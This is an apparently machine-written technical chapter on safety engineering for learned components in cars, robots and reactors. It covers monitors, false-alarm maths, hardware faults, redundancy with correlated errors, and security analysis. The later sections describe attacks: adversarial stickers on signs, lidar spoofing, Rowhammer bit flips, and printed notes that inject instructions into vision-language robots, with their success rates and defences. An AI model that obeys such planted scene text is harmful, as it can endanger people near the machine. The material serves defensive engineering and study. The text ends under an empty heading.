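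Dario and colleagues used three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In this experiment, safety gain is the share of all images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the detector got right and the monitor rejected.

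| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught 48 percent of the errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they rejected 41 percent of all images, and the detector had been correct on about three quarters of those. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. Among the images the monitors accepted, the detector was still wrong 18 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without monitors. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did clearly better than chance by itself, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 11 percent of the images. The operating-conditions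 monitor has a separate justification, because the team has little evidence that the detector works outside a normal approach.

In a second experiment, the team degraded the images with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness. At the lightest level of noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8 percent of the images. At the middle level of frosted blur, it caught 16 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for rare conditions like these, but conclude that the overall loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

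### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

Researchers often grade a monitor by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This can be misleading because unusual inputs are often harmless, and the model can also make errors on familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unlike its training data but irrelevant to its task, so an alarm would interrupt the robot unnecessarily.

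*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the ideal monitor as one that rejects every input the model gets wrong and accepts the rest. This ideal depends on the model, so a team has to recalibrate its monitor when the model changes. Many detectors are also unreliable at the narrower task of recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that some detectors flag an input because the model's answer is uncertain and others because its internal state is unusual, neither of which is the same as the input being unfamiliar. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

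Counting errors is still not enough, because some can do more harm than others. Guerin and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in the road. Their general measures can weight each error by its consequences and include the harm from false alarms, such as a needless stop on a motorway. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a practical way to do this in a simulator. Engineers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. The landing study evaluated its monitors on single images, so it can't show how many bad landings they would prevent.

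### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the detector makes one dangerous mistake every ten hours and the monitor catches it, there are 360 false alarms for every correct one.

Requiring several alarms in a row, as with the stop signs, reduces false alarms but delays the reaction to a real failure. Suppose the monitor flags a fraction r of the frames in which the detector is failing. If the frames are independent, the average wait for k alarms in a row is (1 − rᵏ)/((1 − r)rᵏ) frames. The table uses r = 0.7 and a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

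| Alarms required in a row | Time between false alarms | Average delay in a real failure | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 3 metres |
| 2 | 28 hours | 0.35 seconds | 7 metres |
| 3 | 3.2 years of non-stop driving | 0.64 seconds | 13 metres |

A less rigid rule counts alarms within a short window. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) uses such a rule, with a lower count for switching the alarm off so that it doesn't flicker. Under the table's assumptions, requiring any three alarms in five frames gives an 84 percent chance of reacting to a real failure within half a second, compared with 55 percent for three in a row. But the less rigid rule also causes a false alarm about every six months of non-stop driving, instead of every three years.

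The long gaps between false alarms again depend on the alarms being independent, but in practice false alarms tend to come in bursts. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) tested a phone app that listened for people in distress. One volunteer's phone produced 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours, and merging contiguous alarms with a 30-minute timeout reduced them to 14. A car could not ignore repeated alarms for half an hour, because one of them might be real.

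The figures in the table change greatly if false alarms come in bursts. Suppose the monitor still gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of frames, but each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next frame, perhaps because of a shadow or a dirty lens. Bursts then last ten frames on average, so there are 3.6 an hour. Since 81 percent of them last at least three frames, requiring three alarms in a row would still leave about three false alarms an hour.

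Limiting false alarms over a whole journey is often more useful than limiting them per frame. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds. If the condition does hold, the monitor's alarm threshold can keep the probability of any false alarm during an episode below a chosen limit. To guarantee at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in an hour by limiting each frame separately, a team might need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 3.6 million frames.

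### When to rely on a confidence value

Adelard advises engineers not to treat a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. The value usually comes from the same component that may be failing, so whatever makes the component's output wrong can also make the confidence value wrong. Adelard also warns against relying heavily on monitors that detect out-of-distribution inputs. It recommends making the AI more robust and using the hazard analysis to explore what happens when such inputs cause errors.

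The lidar experiment supports this advice. When Yatbaz and colleagues used low confidence as the alarm, it did worse than chance at finding frames with missed road users. They suggest that those frames tended to contain more objects, so at least one was likely to get a high score. Zouzou and colleagues also describe raw confidence scores as unreliable, so they use conformal prediction.

Calibration solves part of the problem by comparing the scores with real errors on separate data. An engineer can rely on a calibrated value if the calibration data resemble the data in operation, the error concerns an answer the component gave, and the required error rate is high enough to test. Setting a margin around a detected runway can meet these conditions. Adelard's advice applies when the value comes straight from the model, the detector may have missed the object, conditions have changed since calibration,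 or the claim concerns very rare failures.

A team should keep checking the calibration in service, but this is often difficult. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that the right answers are often unavailable during operation, so teams watch for changes in the inputs and outputs instead. After each flight, however, the developers of a landing system could use the aircraft's recorded position and a survey of the airport to work out where the runway was in each image, and check whether the box contained it.

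### What the system should do with an alarm

An alarm is only useful if the system has a good response to it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robot arms by saving the state of each attempt at many points, restarting from those points and comparing the results of different responses. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it continued. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same movement reduced the robot's chances.

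They also calculated when stopping and restarting is worthwhile, counting task time and resets. Even if a detector identified every failure immediately, unnecessary restarts would outweigh its benefit once false alarms occurred in more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts. If a missed alarm could injure somebody, more false alarms would be acceptable, provided that the response to them was safe.

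The response should therefore match the kind of alarm and how long it lasts.

| Alarm | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Outside the operating conditions | Don't start the function. If it is already running, return to permitted conditions or end it safely, for example by abandoning a landing approach. |
| Input unlike the training data | Slow down, rely more on other sensors and save the input for the developers. |
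| Uncertain answer or several possible answers | Act on the most dangerous plausible answer, such as "pedestrian" instead of "statue". |
| Frames or sensors disagree | Use the more cautious reading while collecting more evidence. |
| Alarm persists, or the monitor stops working | Switch to the backup. |

When a person has to respond, time is often the main limit. A car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the situation and take control. The car's software therefore has to respond first, for example by slowing down, and can then ask the driver to take over. Adelard warns that requiring a person to approve decisions may not suit systems that act quickly. The operator of a slow chemical process may have several minutes, but the conventional trip must still work if nobody responds.

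Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust the monitor. An operator who gets 36 an hour will probably start to dismiss them unread. Each alarm should show what triggered it, for example "camera image unlike training data" rather than "low confidence", so that the operator knows what to check. Adelard recommends that operators be able to consult logs, adjust settings and return the system to a trusted state. Even with these measures, a wrong but plausible answer may not trigger an alarm.

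## What redundancy protects against

A wrong but plausible answer can get past a monitor, so engineers often run two or more copies of a component and compare their answers. This redundancy works when the copies fail separately. Chips usually fail separately because a particle of radiation that hits one misses the other. But two neural networks often fail together because they learned from similar data and have the same gaps.

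In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate protections fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Even a rare shared cause can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000, and 5 percent of those failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. The two would then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, compared with about once in a million if their failures were independent.

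### Faults in the chip

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, and can happen when radiation strikes a memory cell. Worn or badly made circuits can also give wrong results repeatedly. Many of these faults have no effect, and some crash the program. The most dangerous outcome is silent data corruption, in which the chip produces a wrong result without signaling an error.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a case from a proton-beam test of a chip running an image classifier. The classifier labelled 61 images correctly, then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the images kept changing. All health indicators stayed normal, and the error continued until a scheduled reload of the chip. A detector stuck on "clear road" could also show normal health indicators.

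Engineers can cause such faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. They run the model on a fixed set of inputs, repeat the run with one fault added, and record whether the output stayed the same, the system reported an error, or the output was wrong with no error reported. After thousands of runs, they multiply the share of faults that had dangerous outcomes by the chip's fault rate. If a chip has one fault per million hours and 2 percent of faults make the detector miss a person without reporting an error, the dangerous failure rate from this source is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

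Researchers can inject faults with a particle beam, a circuit simulation or software. According to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), a particle beam reproduces real conditions best but reveals little about how the fault spreads inside the chip, which a circuit simulation can show. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) used software to flip bits on a working chip during matrix multiplications. Because it did so at rates well above those in real training systems, the test shows how a model reacts to faults but not how often they occur.

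Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) down to its logic gates and ran 63 small programs on it, each time with one point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1. They recorded about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 cases in which the chip reported an error or hung. About 51 percent of the corrupted values had become zero, and 48 percent had become another ordinary number. Only 1 percent were infinite or "not a number", the values that software checks most often look for. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40 percent had just one wrong bit, so a test that flips single bits does not reproduce most of these errors.

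### Defences against hardware faults

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data, typically enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. It protects stored data but not the calculations done with it. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with error-correcting memory, and faults in its unprotected logic still corrupted results.

Duplicated execution also protects the calculations. According to Tung and colleagues, running everything twice and comparing the results takes about twice as much computing, and running it three times so that a vote can correct errors takes about three times as much. The copies should run on different hardware, since a permanently damaged circuit can produce the same error each time.

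A checksum takes less computation. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4), to get 17 and 39. The columns of weights add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the inputs gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, the same as 17 + 39. If a fault turns the 39 into 7, the totals no longer match. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested a more elaborate check that can also locate and repair errors. In one set of 60 injected faults, it repaired 59 exactly and triggered a recalculation for the other. Another check in the comparison detected none of ten faults when all the errors fell in a single row, so a team has to test its checks against realistic patterns of error.

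Range limits on activations, the values that neurons pass on, add even less overhead. Computers store a decimal number partly as an exponent, and flipping the exponent's highest bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which flips in the high exponent bits caused disproportionately large errors in a network's output. If no activation exceeded 20 during testing, software can cap anything larger at 20. But a cap can't correct a value that has become zero, and Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits flipped less often than others. They studied permanent defects, so the proportions may differ for faults caused by radiation. Range limits are useful, but they can't replace duplicated execution where the safety case depends on detecting most corruption.

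Hardware faults can also occur while a model is being trained. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that checking for "not a number" values let many training runs recover instead of crashing, but in one common 16-bit number format some models still became much worse without any warning. If a chance fault in one chip damages a model this way, every car that receives the model has the same defect. Comparing the outputs of two healthy chips in the car will not reveal it, because both will produce the same wrong answer.

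### The variance of difficulty

Running one detector on two chips therefore does not protect the pedestrian in the reflective jacket. A team might train a second detector instead. This resembles N-version programming, a method Butler and Finelli considered in which separately written programs vote on the result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

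Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why separate development does not guarantee separate failures. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagined drawing versions at random from all those that programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of versions that get it wrong, which is a measure of how difficult x is. The average of θ over the inputs met in use is p, the failure rate of a typical version. Two versions drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging that over all inputs gives:

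P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose each model fails half the time on 1 percent of inputs, the difficult ones, and once in 10,000 tries on the rest. Each model's overall failure rate, p, is then 0.51 percent. If the two models' failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0026 percent of inputs. But both fail a quarter of the time on the difficult inputs, so the actual rate is 0.25 percent, which is nearly a hundred times higher and only about half the failure rate of a single model.

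A majority vote among three such models is no better than one model. On a difficult input, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5, the same as for one. If 60 percent of models failed on each difficult input, the majority would be wrong on about 65 percent of them, so voting would make the system worse.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million.

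Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases.

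Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged in the original paper that the experiment covered one small problem and that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. The experiment shows that nobody can calculate the benefit of separate versions by multiplying their failure rates, but it doesn't show that separate versions are useless. According to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Airbus has used diverse software in flight controls for decades, apparently without a critical failure in the functions that have it. That record supports the method, but it doesn't show how much diversity contributed.

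### How often trained models err together

The closest modern equivalent for a car is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which compares object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counts both missed objects and false detections. The table shows how often both detectors in a pair made the same error. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, gives the highest rate of shared errors that two independent detectors with the same total of errors could reach.

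| Pair of detectors | Errors in common | Highest rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, with different designs | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD, with different designs | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Using different designs clearly helps, but even the best pair of detectors erred together nearly twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. YOLOv8n alone was wrong 19.4 percent of the time, while five different detectors were all wrong in 4.4 percent of cases. No voting rule can fix those cases, because none of the detectors gave the correct answer. Voting also loses some of the correct answers that only a minority gave. On the usual accuracy score, a majority vote of all five reached 0.559, below the best single detector's 0.588, though a vote of four reached 0.609.

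Language models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern, while human forecasters usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between models estimating quantities, which fell to about 0.65 with measures that give extreme items less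 influence.

Identical wrong answers are worse than different ones, because a comparator can raise an alarm only when answers differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect majority voting. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

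These percentages concern text, so they matter to a team that drafts a reactor's shutdown code with one language model and reviews it with another, but they don't transfer to a pedestrian detector. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Review by a second language model can find mistakes, but it falls short of the independent verification that EASA asks for.

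### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities. It needs a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B so simple that it may have no design faults at all. Either channel must be able to make the system safe without the other. Their bound is:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

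The system fails only if both channels fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. The system's chance of failing on a given demand is then at most the chance that A fails on that demand and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once their probabilities are known, because a difficult demand makes A more likely to fail but doesn't affect whether B has a fault.

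Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is an example. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors saw a 1 percent chance that the second system's design contains a fault, the chance of both systems failing on the same demand would be at most one in 100,000. The 1 percent is the assessors' estimate that a fault exists, so it can't come from a test in which the second system failed on one demand in 100. A single failure caused by that system's design would disprove the claim that the design has no fault, and the team would have to replace the system.

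The bound also assumes that the safety requirement both channels implement is right and that the channels share almost no machinery. It excludes hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately. Assessors also have to estimate both probabilities, and a doubt about the requirement would raise both estimates at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for common causes. They suggest 10⁻⁵, which would double the Sizewell figure to one failure in 50,000. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have a fault but almost never fails.

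This arrangement suits the chemical reactor. A learned component could recognise a dangerous reaction early and shut off the heating, with the pressure switch and relay as channel B. The arrangement doesn't suit a pair of pedestrian detectors, since nobody can credibly claim that a large neural network might be perfect. It also reduces availability, because a false alarm from either channel shuts the system down.

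### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers divide one safety requirement between two redundant channels and develop each to a lower ASIL. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, for example, or one at C and one at A. The channels must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself.

A learned detector fails the second condition. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affected BMW's first system that lets the driver look away, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified account of the design, camera, lidar and radar channels each check the distance to obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one. Each channel sometimes misses an obstacle, so none meets the requirement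 alone. BMW's engineers therefore could not lower any channel's integrity level, even though the vote prevents a software or hardware error in one channel from affecting the car.

The rule is a sensible precaution for neural networks, although it can look wasteful because the vote does reduce risk. Two detectors developed to ASIL B with similar training data could both miss the same pedestrian, and the lower level would also have allowed less care in building them. Decomposition is easier to defend when a simple channel can meet the whole requirement. ISO 26262 then lets that channel keep the full level, while the learned component needs only ordinary quality management. The reactor could follow the same pattern under IEC 61508, with the integrity claim made for the trip.

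### Pairing different sensors

Where no simple channel exists, different sensors are usually a better choice than two networks that use the same camera. For channels of different kinds, the joint failure rate that Littlewood and Rushby quote is:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance measures whether inputs that are difficult for one channel are also difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose a camera and a radar each have the failure pattern of the earlier example, in which 1 percent of encounters cause a sensor to fail half the time. If low sun causes the camera's difficult encounters and something unrelated causes the radar's, so that the two never coincide, both sensors fail on only 0.0001 percent of encounters, about 26 times less often than if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each sensor's difficult encounters are the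 same ones, both fail on 0.025 percent, about ten times more often than if their failures were independent.

The scene can cause some channels to fail together. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. In one of their examples, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, they add one miss to each count and two to the number of encounters, which gives estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two channels miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters. Without assuming independence, the team would need about 100,000 successful stops by the whole system to support such a figure.

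But suppose that in one encounter in 2,000, something about the scene hides the pedestrian from both radar and lidar. The vote then fails at least that often, which is about 45 times the estimated rate. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 61 percent chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each channel's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane, and re-enacting rare scenarios on a test track. Difficulty varies less within one scenario, so multiplying the channels' failure rates is less misleading.

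Other overlaps come from the equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns about software that delays or freezes sensor data before the system combines it, and about calibration errors, which shift where a sensor places objects while the sensor appears to be working normally. In 2008, a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data caused an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no diverse backup, although other parts of the flight controls did.

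The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of safety. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, and notes that a car may have enough sensing overall but too little in one area around it. A team can list the conditions that defeat each sensor and find the ones that defeat more than one. It can then record all the sensors on the same encounters and count how often they fail together. To show with 95 percent confidence that two sensors both fail on fewer than 0.025 percent of encounters, the team needs about 12,000 encounters without a joint failure, with the same mix of sun, rain and stationary vehicles that the car will meet on the road.

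## Analysing and resisting attacks

Failure rates, such as the 0.025 percent calculated for a camera and a radar, apply when inputs arrive by chance, but not when an attacker chooses them. Suppose 2,000 cars with the same detector pass a junction every day, and the detector misses one stop sign in 500. If the misses fall evenly across signs, about four cars a day will miss the one at that junction. If somebody alters the sign in a way the detector can't handle, all 2,000 may miss it, because they run the same network. A test with no misses on 1,500 signs is weak evidence about this risk, since nobody had altered those signs to defeat the detector.

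Security engineers rate an attack by how hard it would be to carry out rather than by how often the harmful input occurs naturally.

### From hazards to security requirements

The car industry's standard for this work is ISO/SAE 21434, whose central method is a threat analysis and risk assessment. A team can combine it with the hazard analysis:

1. List the hazards, as for any safety function.
2. For each hazard, ask whether somebody could cause it on purpose, and through which entry point.
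3. Rate the harm, using the same severity classes as the safety engineers.
4. Rate the feasibility of the attack from very low to high. One method scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker would need.
5. Combine harm and feasibility into a risk value, decide whether to accept the risk, and write security requirements for the risks that need reducing.

The table applies these steps to a car and a chemical reactor. The ratings are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one.

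| Hazard | Deliberate cause | Feasibility | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives past a stop sign | Somebody alters the sign | High, because anybody can reach it | Compare detected signs with a map and slow down if they disagree |
| Car brakes hard on a clear road | Somebody sends false echoes to the lidar | Medium, because it takes special equipment and good aim | Brake gently until another type of sensor confirms the obstacle |
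| Brakes act on a false command | Somebody sends messages on the car's internal network | Low from outside if the network is well separated | Authenticate every message that affects braking |
| Reactor overheats and the trip doesn't act | Somebody reprograms the trip remotely | Very low for a relay, higher for a programmable trip | Keep the trip off the plant network |

A joint analysis also affects the ASIL. ISO 26262 allows a lower level when the dangerous situation is rare, but an attacker can wait for that situation or create it. It therefore makes sense not to lower the level for rarity when the cause is deliberate. The feasibility ratings go out of date, because an attack that needed an expert last year may need only a downloaded program today. The team has to repeat step 4 whenever new attacks become public.

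Industrial plants use the IEC 62443 series. Engineers divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control every connection between zones. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, for casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for skilled attackers with extensive resources. Engineers cannot convert these levels into SILs, because a security level describes a kind of attacker and a SIL is a range of failure rates.

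UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's process for managing cyber risk and then approves each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must also monitor attacks on vehicles already on the road and respond to them. The regulation does not set a maximum success rate for attacks on a detector, so the manufacturer must argue that its protection is good enough.

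### Altered signs and false signals

The best-known attacks on learned components use stickers or posters that make a detector miss a traffic sign or see one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which tested three published methods of hiding signs on four recent production cars. They didn't have access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available models and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars.

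The tests covered 30 combinations of attack method, car and sign type that the car can read, with three runs each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the same car missed a stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' success rate was therefore 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The reported rates also predicted poorly which method would work. The method with a reported rate of 89.8 percent failed on every car, while one with 18.9 percent produced one of the two successes.

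The result is reassuring about attackers who copy a published attack, but less so about the cars' resistance to attack in general. Three failures in a row show only, with 95 percent confidence, that an attack's true success rate is below 63 percent. The team also drove at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons and did not tailor the stickers to any of the cars. An attacker who bought one of these cars could keep trying designs until one worked.

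Wang and colleagues found a feature that may explain part of the gap. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars remembered it until they had driven past its position, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To insert a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability q at each of n independent moments, the chances are:

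P(sign stays hidden) = qⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding a sign works 3 percent of the time and inserting one works 97 percent of the time. The memory that protects a car from missing a real stop sign therefore makes it more likely to act on a false one. This memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, however, because the only car without it resisted every sticker, and the car that missed the stop signs has it.

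Attacks can also affect networks that plan the whole drive. *Off the Rails* (2026) used a simulator to test a printed patch designed to work in many scenes. The patch raised one planner's rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. On a sample drive, a patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged, so the harm came from the design rather than the presence of an odd object. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that produce written reasoning, in simulations where each action affects what the car meets next. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, too few to support a general failure rate. The effect also varied by model, and one model often left the road even without an attack.

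Attackers can also target the sensor directly. False laser pulses can make a lidar detect objects that aren't there, a bright light can blind a camera, and a transmitter can imitate the signals of navigation satellites. These attacks generally require more equipment than a sticker, and the attacker may have to track a moving vehicle, but the attacks can affect conventional software as well as learned components.

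### Instructions in the scene

Some robots and experimental vehicles use vision-language models, which process images and text together. Text on a sign or a piece of paper can influence what these machines do, much as an operator's command would, so an attacker doesn't need access to their software or network.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographs of a robot's table. The models had to choose an item and the basket it belonged in, while the picture contained a printed note intended to change their choice. Over 1,800 trials per model, the notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never had this effect. Spelling out the sorting rule in the operator's command raised the attack's success rate on Gemini from 21.3 to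 41.2 percent.

Carefully designed signs succeed more often. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used software to search for effective wording and appearance. Their best success rates in simulation were 95.5 percent against a drone tracking objects, 81.8 percent against a driving system and 72.8 percent against a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87 percent. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80 percent in real-world tests, but lower rates at longer distances. Samarakoon's figures are averages over 20 fixed notes, so a safety team should not treat 29 percent as an upper limit.

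These experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones may resist better, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, tested 12 models and found that larger ones were generally easier to influence with text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to the model overlooking the notes, so a version that reads small print better could be more vulnerable.

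Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene prevented 75 to 100 percent of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate call prevented 85 to 100 percent. Covering all text before the model received the image prevented all of them, but a robot that has to read medicine labels or warehouse shelves can't use this defence. The notes were not designed to get past these defences, so the figures probably overstate how well the defences work.

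If the robot can hurt somebody, conventional software should still limit its speed, force and reach. With those limits in place, a note that causes the model to choose the wrong basket for an apple is a nuisance, but it becomes a safety problem if the same model can set the arm's speed near a person.

### Deliberate memory faults

Bit flips from radiation are random hardware faults, but an attacker can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. *GPUHammer* (2025) first showed this on Nvidia graphics processors, where the flipped bits reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. Error-correcting memory was the recommended defence.

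Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that this defence is not enough. With error correction off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation processor. With error correction on, the model they tested had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each uncorrectable error made the processor unusable until a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so an attacker could keep it out of service for up to a quarter of the time. They also showed that a user with ordinary rights could gain full control of the computer.

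For a safety engineer, the rate of faults matters as much as the damage each one does. A calculation that assumes one chance fault per million hours underestimates the rate by a factor of a million if an attacker can cause one every hour. Error correction also protects much less against an attacker, who can keep trying until more bits flip together than the memory can detect.

The attacker must already be able to run a program on the same processor. An attacker could plausibly do this on a shared cloud server or a plant computer that several suppliers use, but would find it much harder in a car that runs only software signed by its manufacturer. The practical requirements are to keep untrusted programs off any processor that a safety function uses, and to run the checker on separate hardware.

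### The price of robustness

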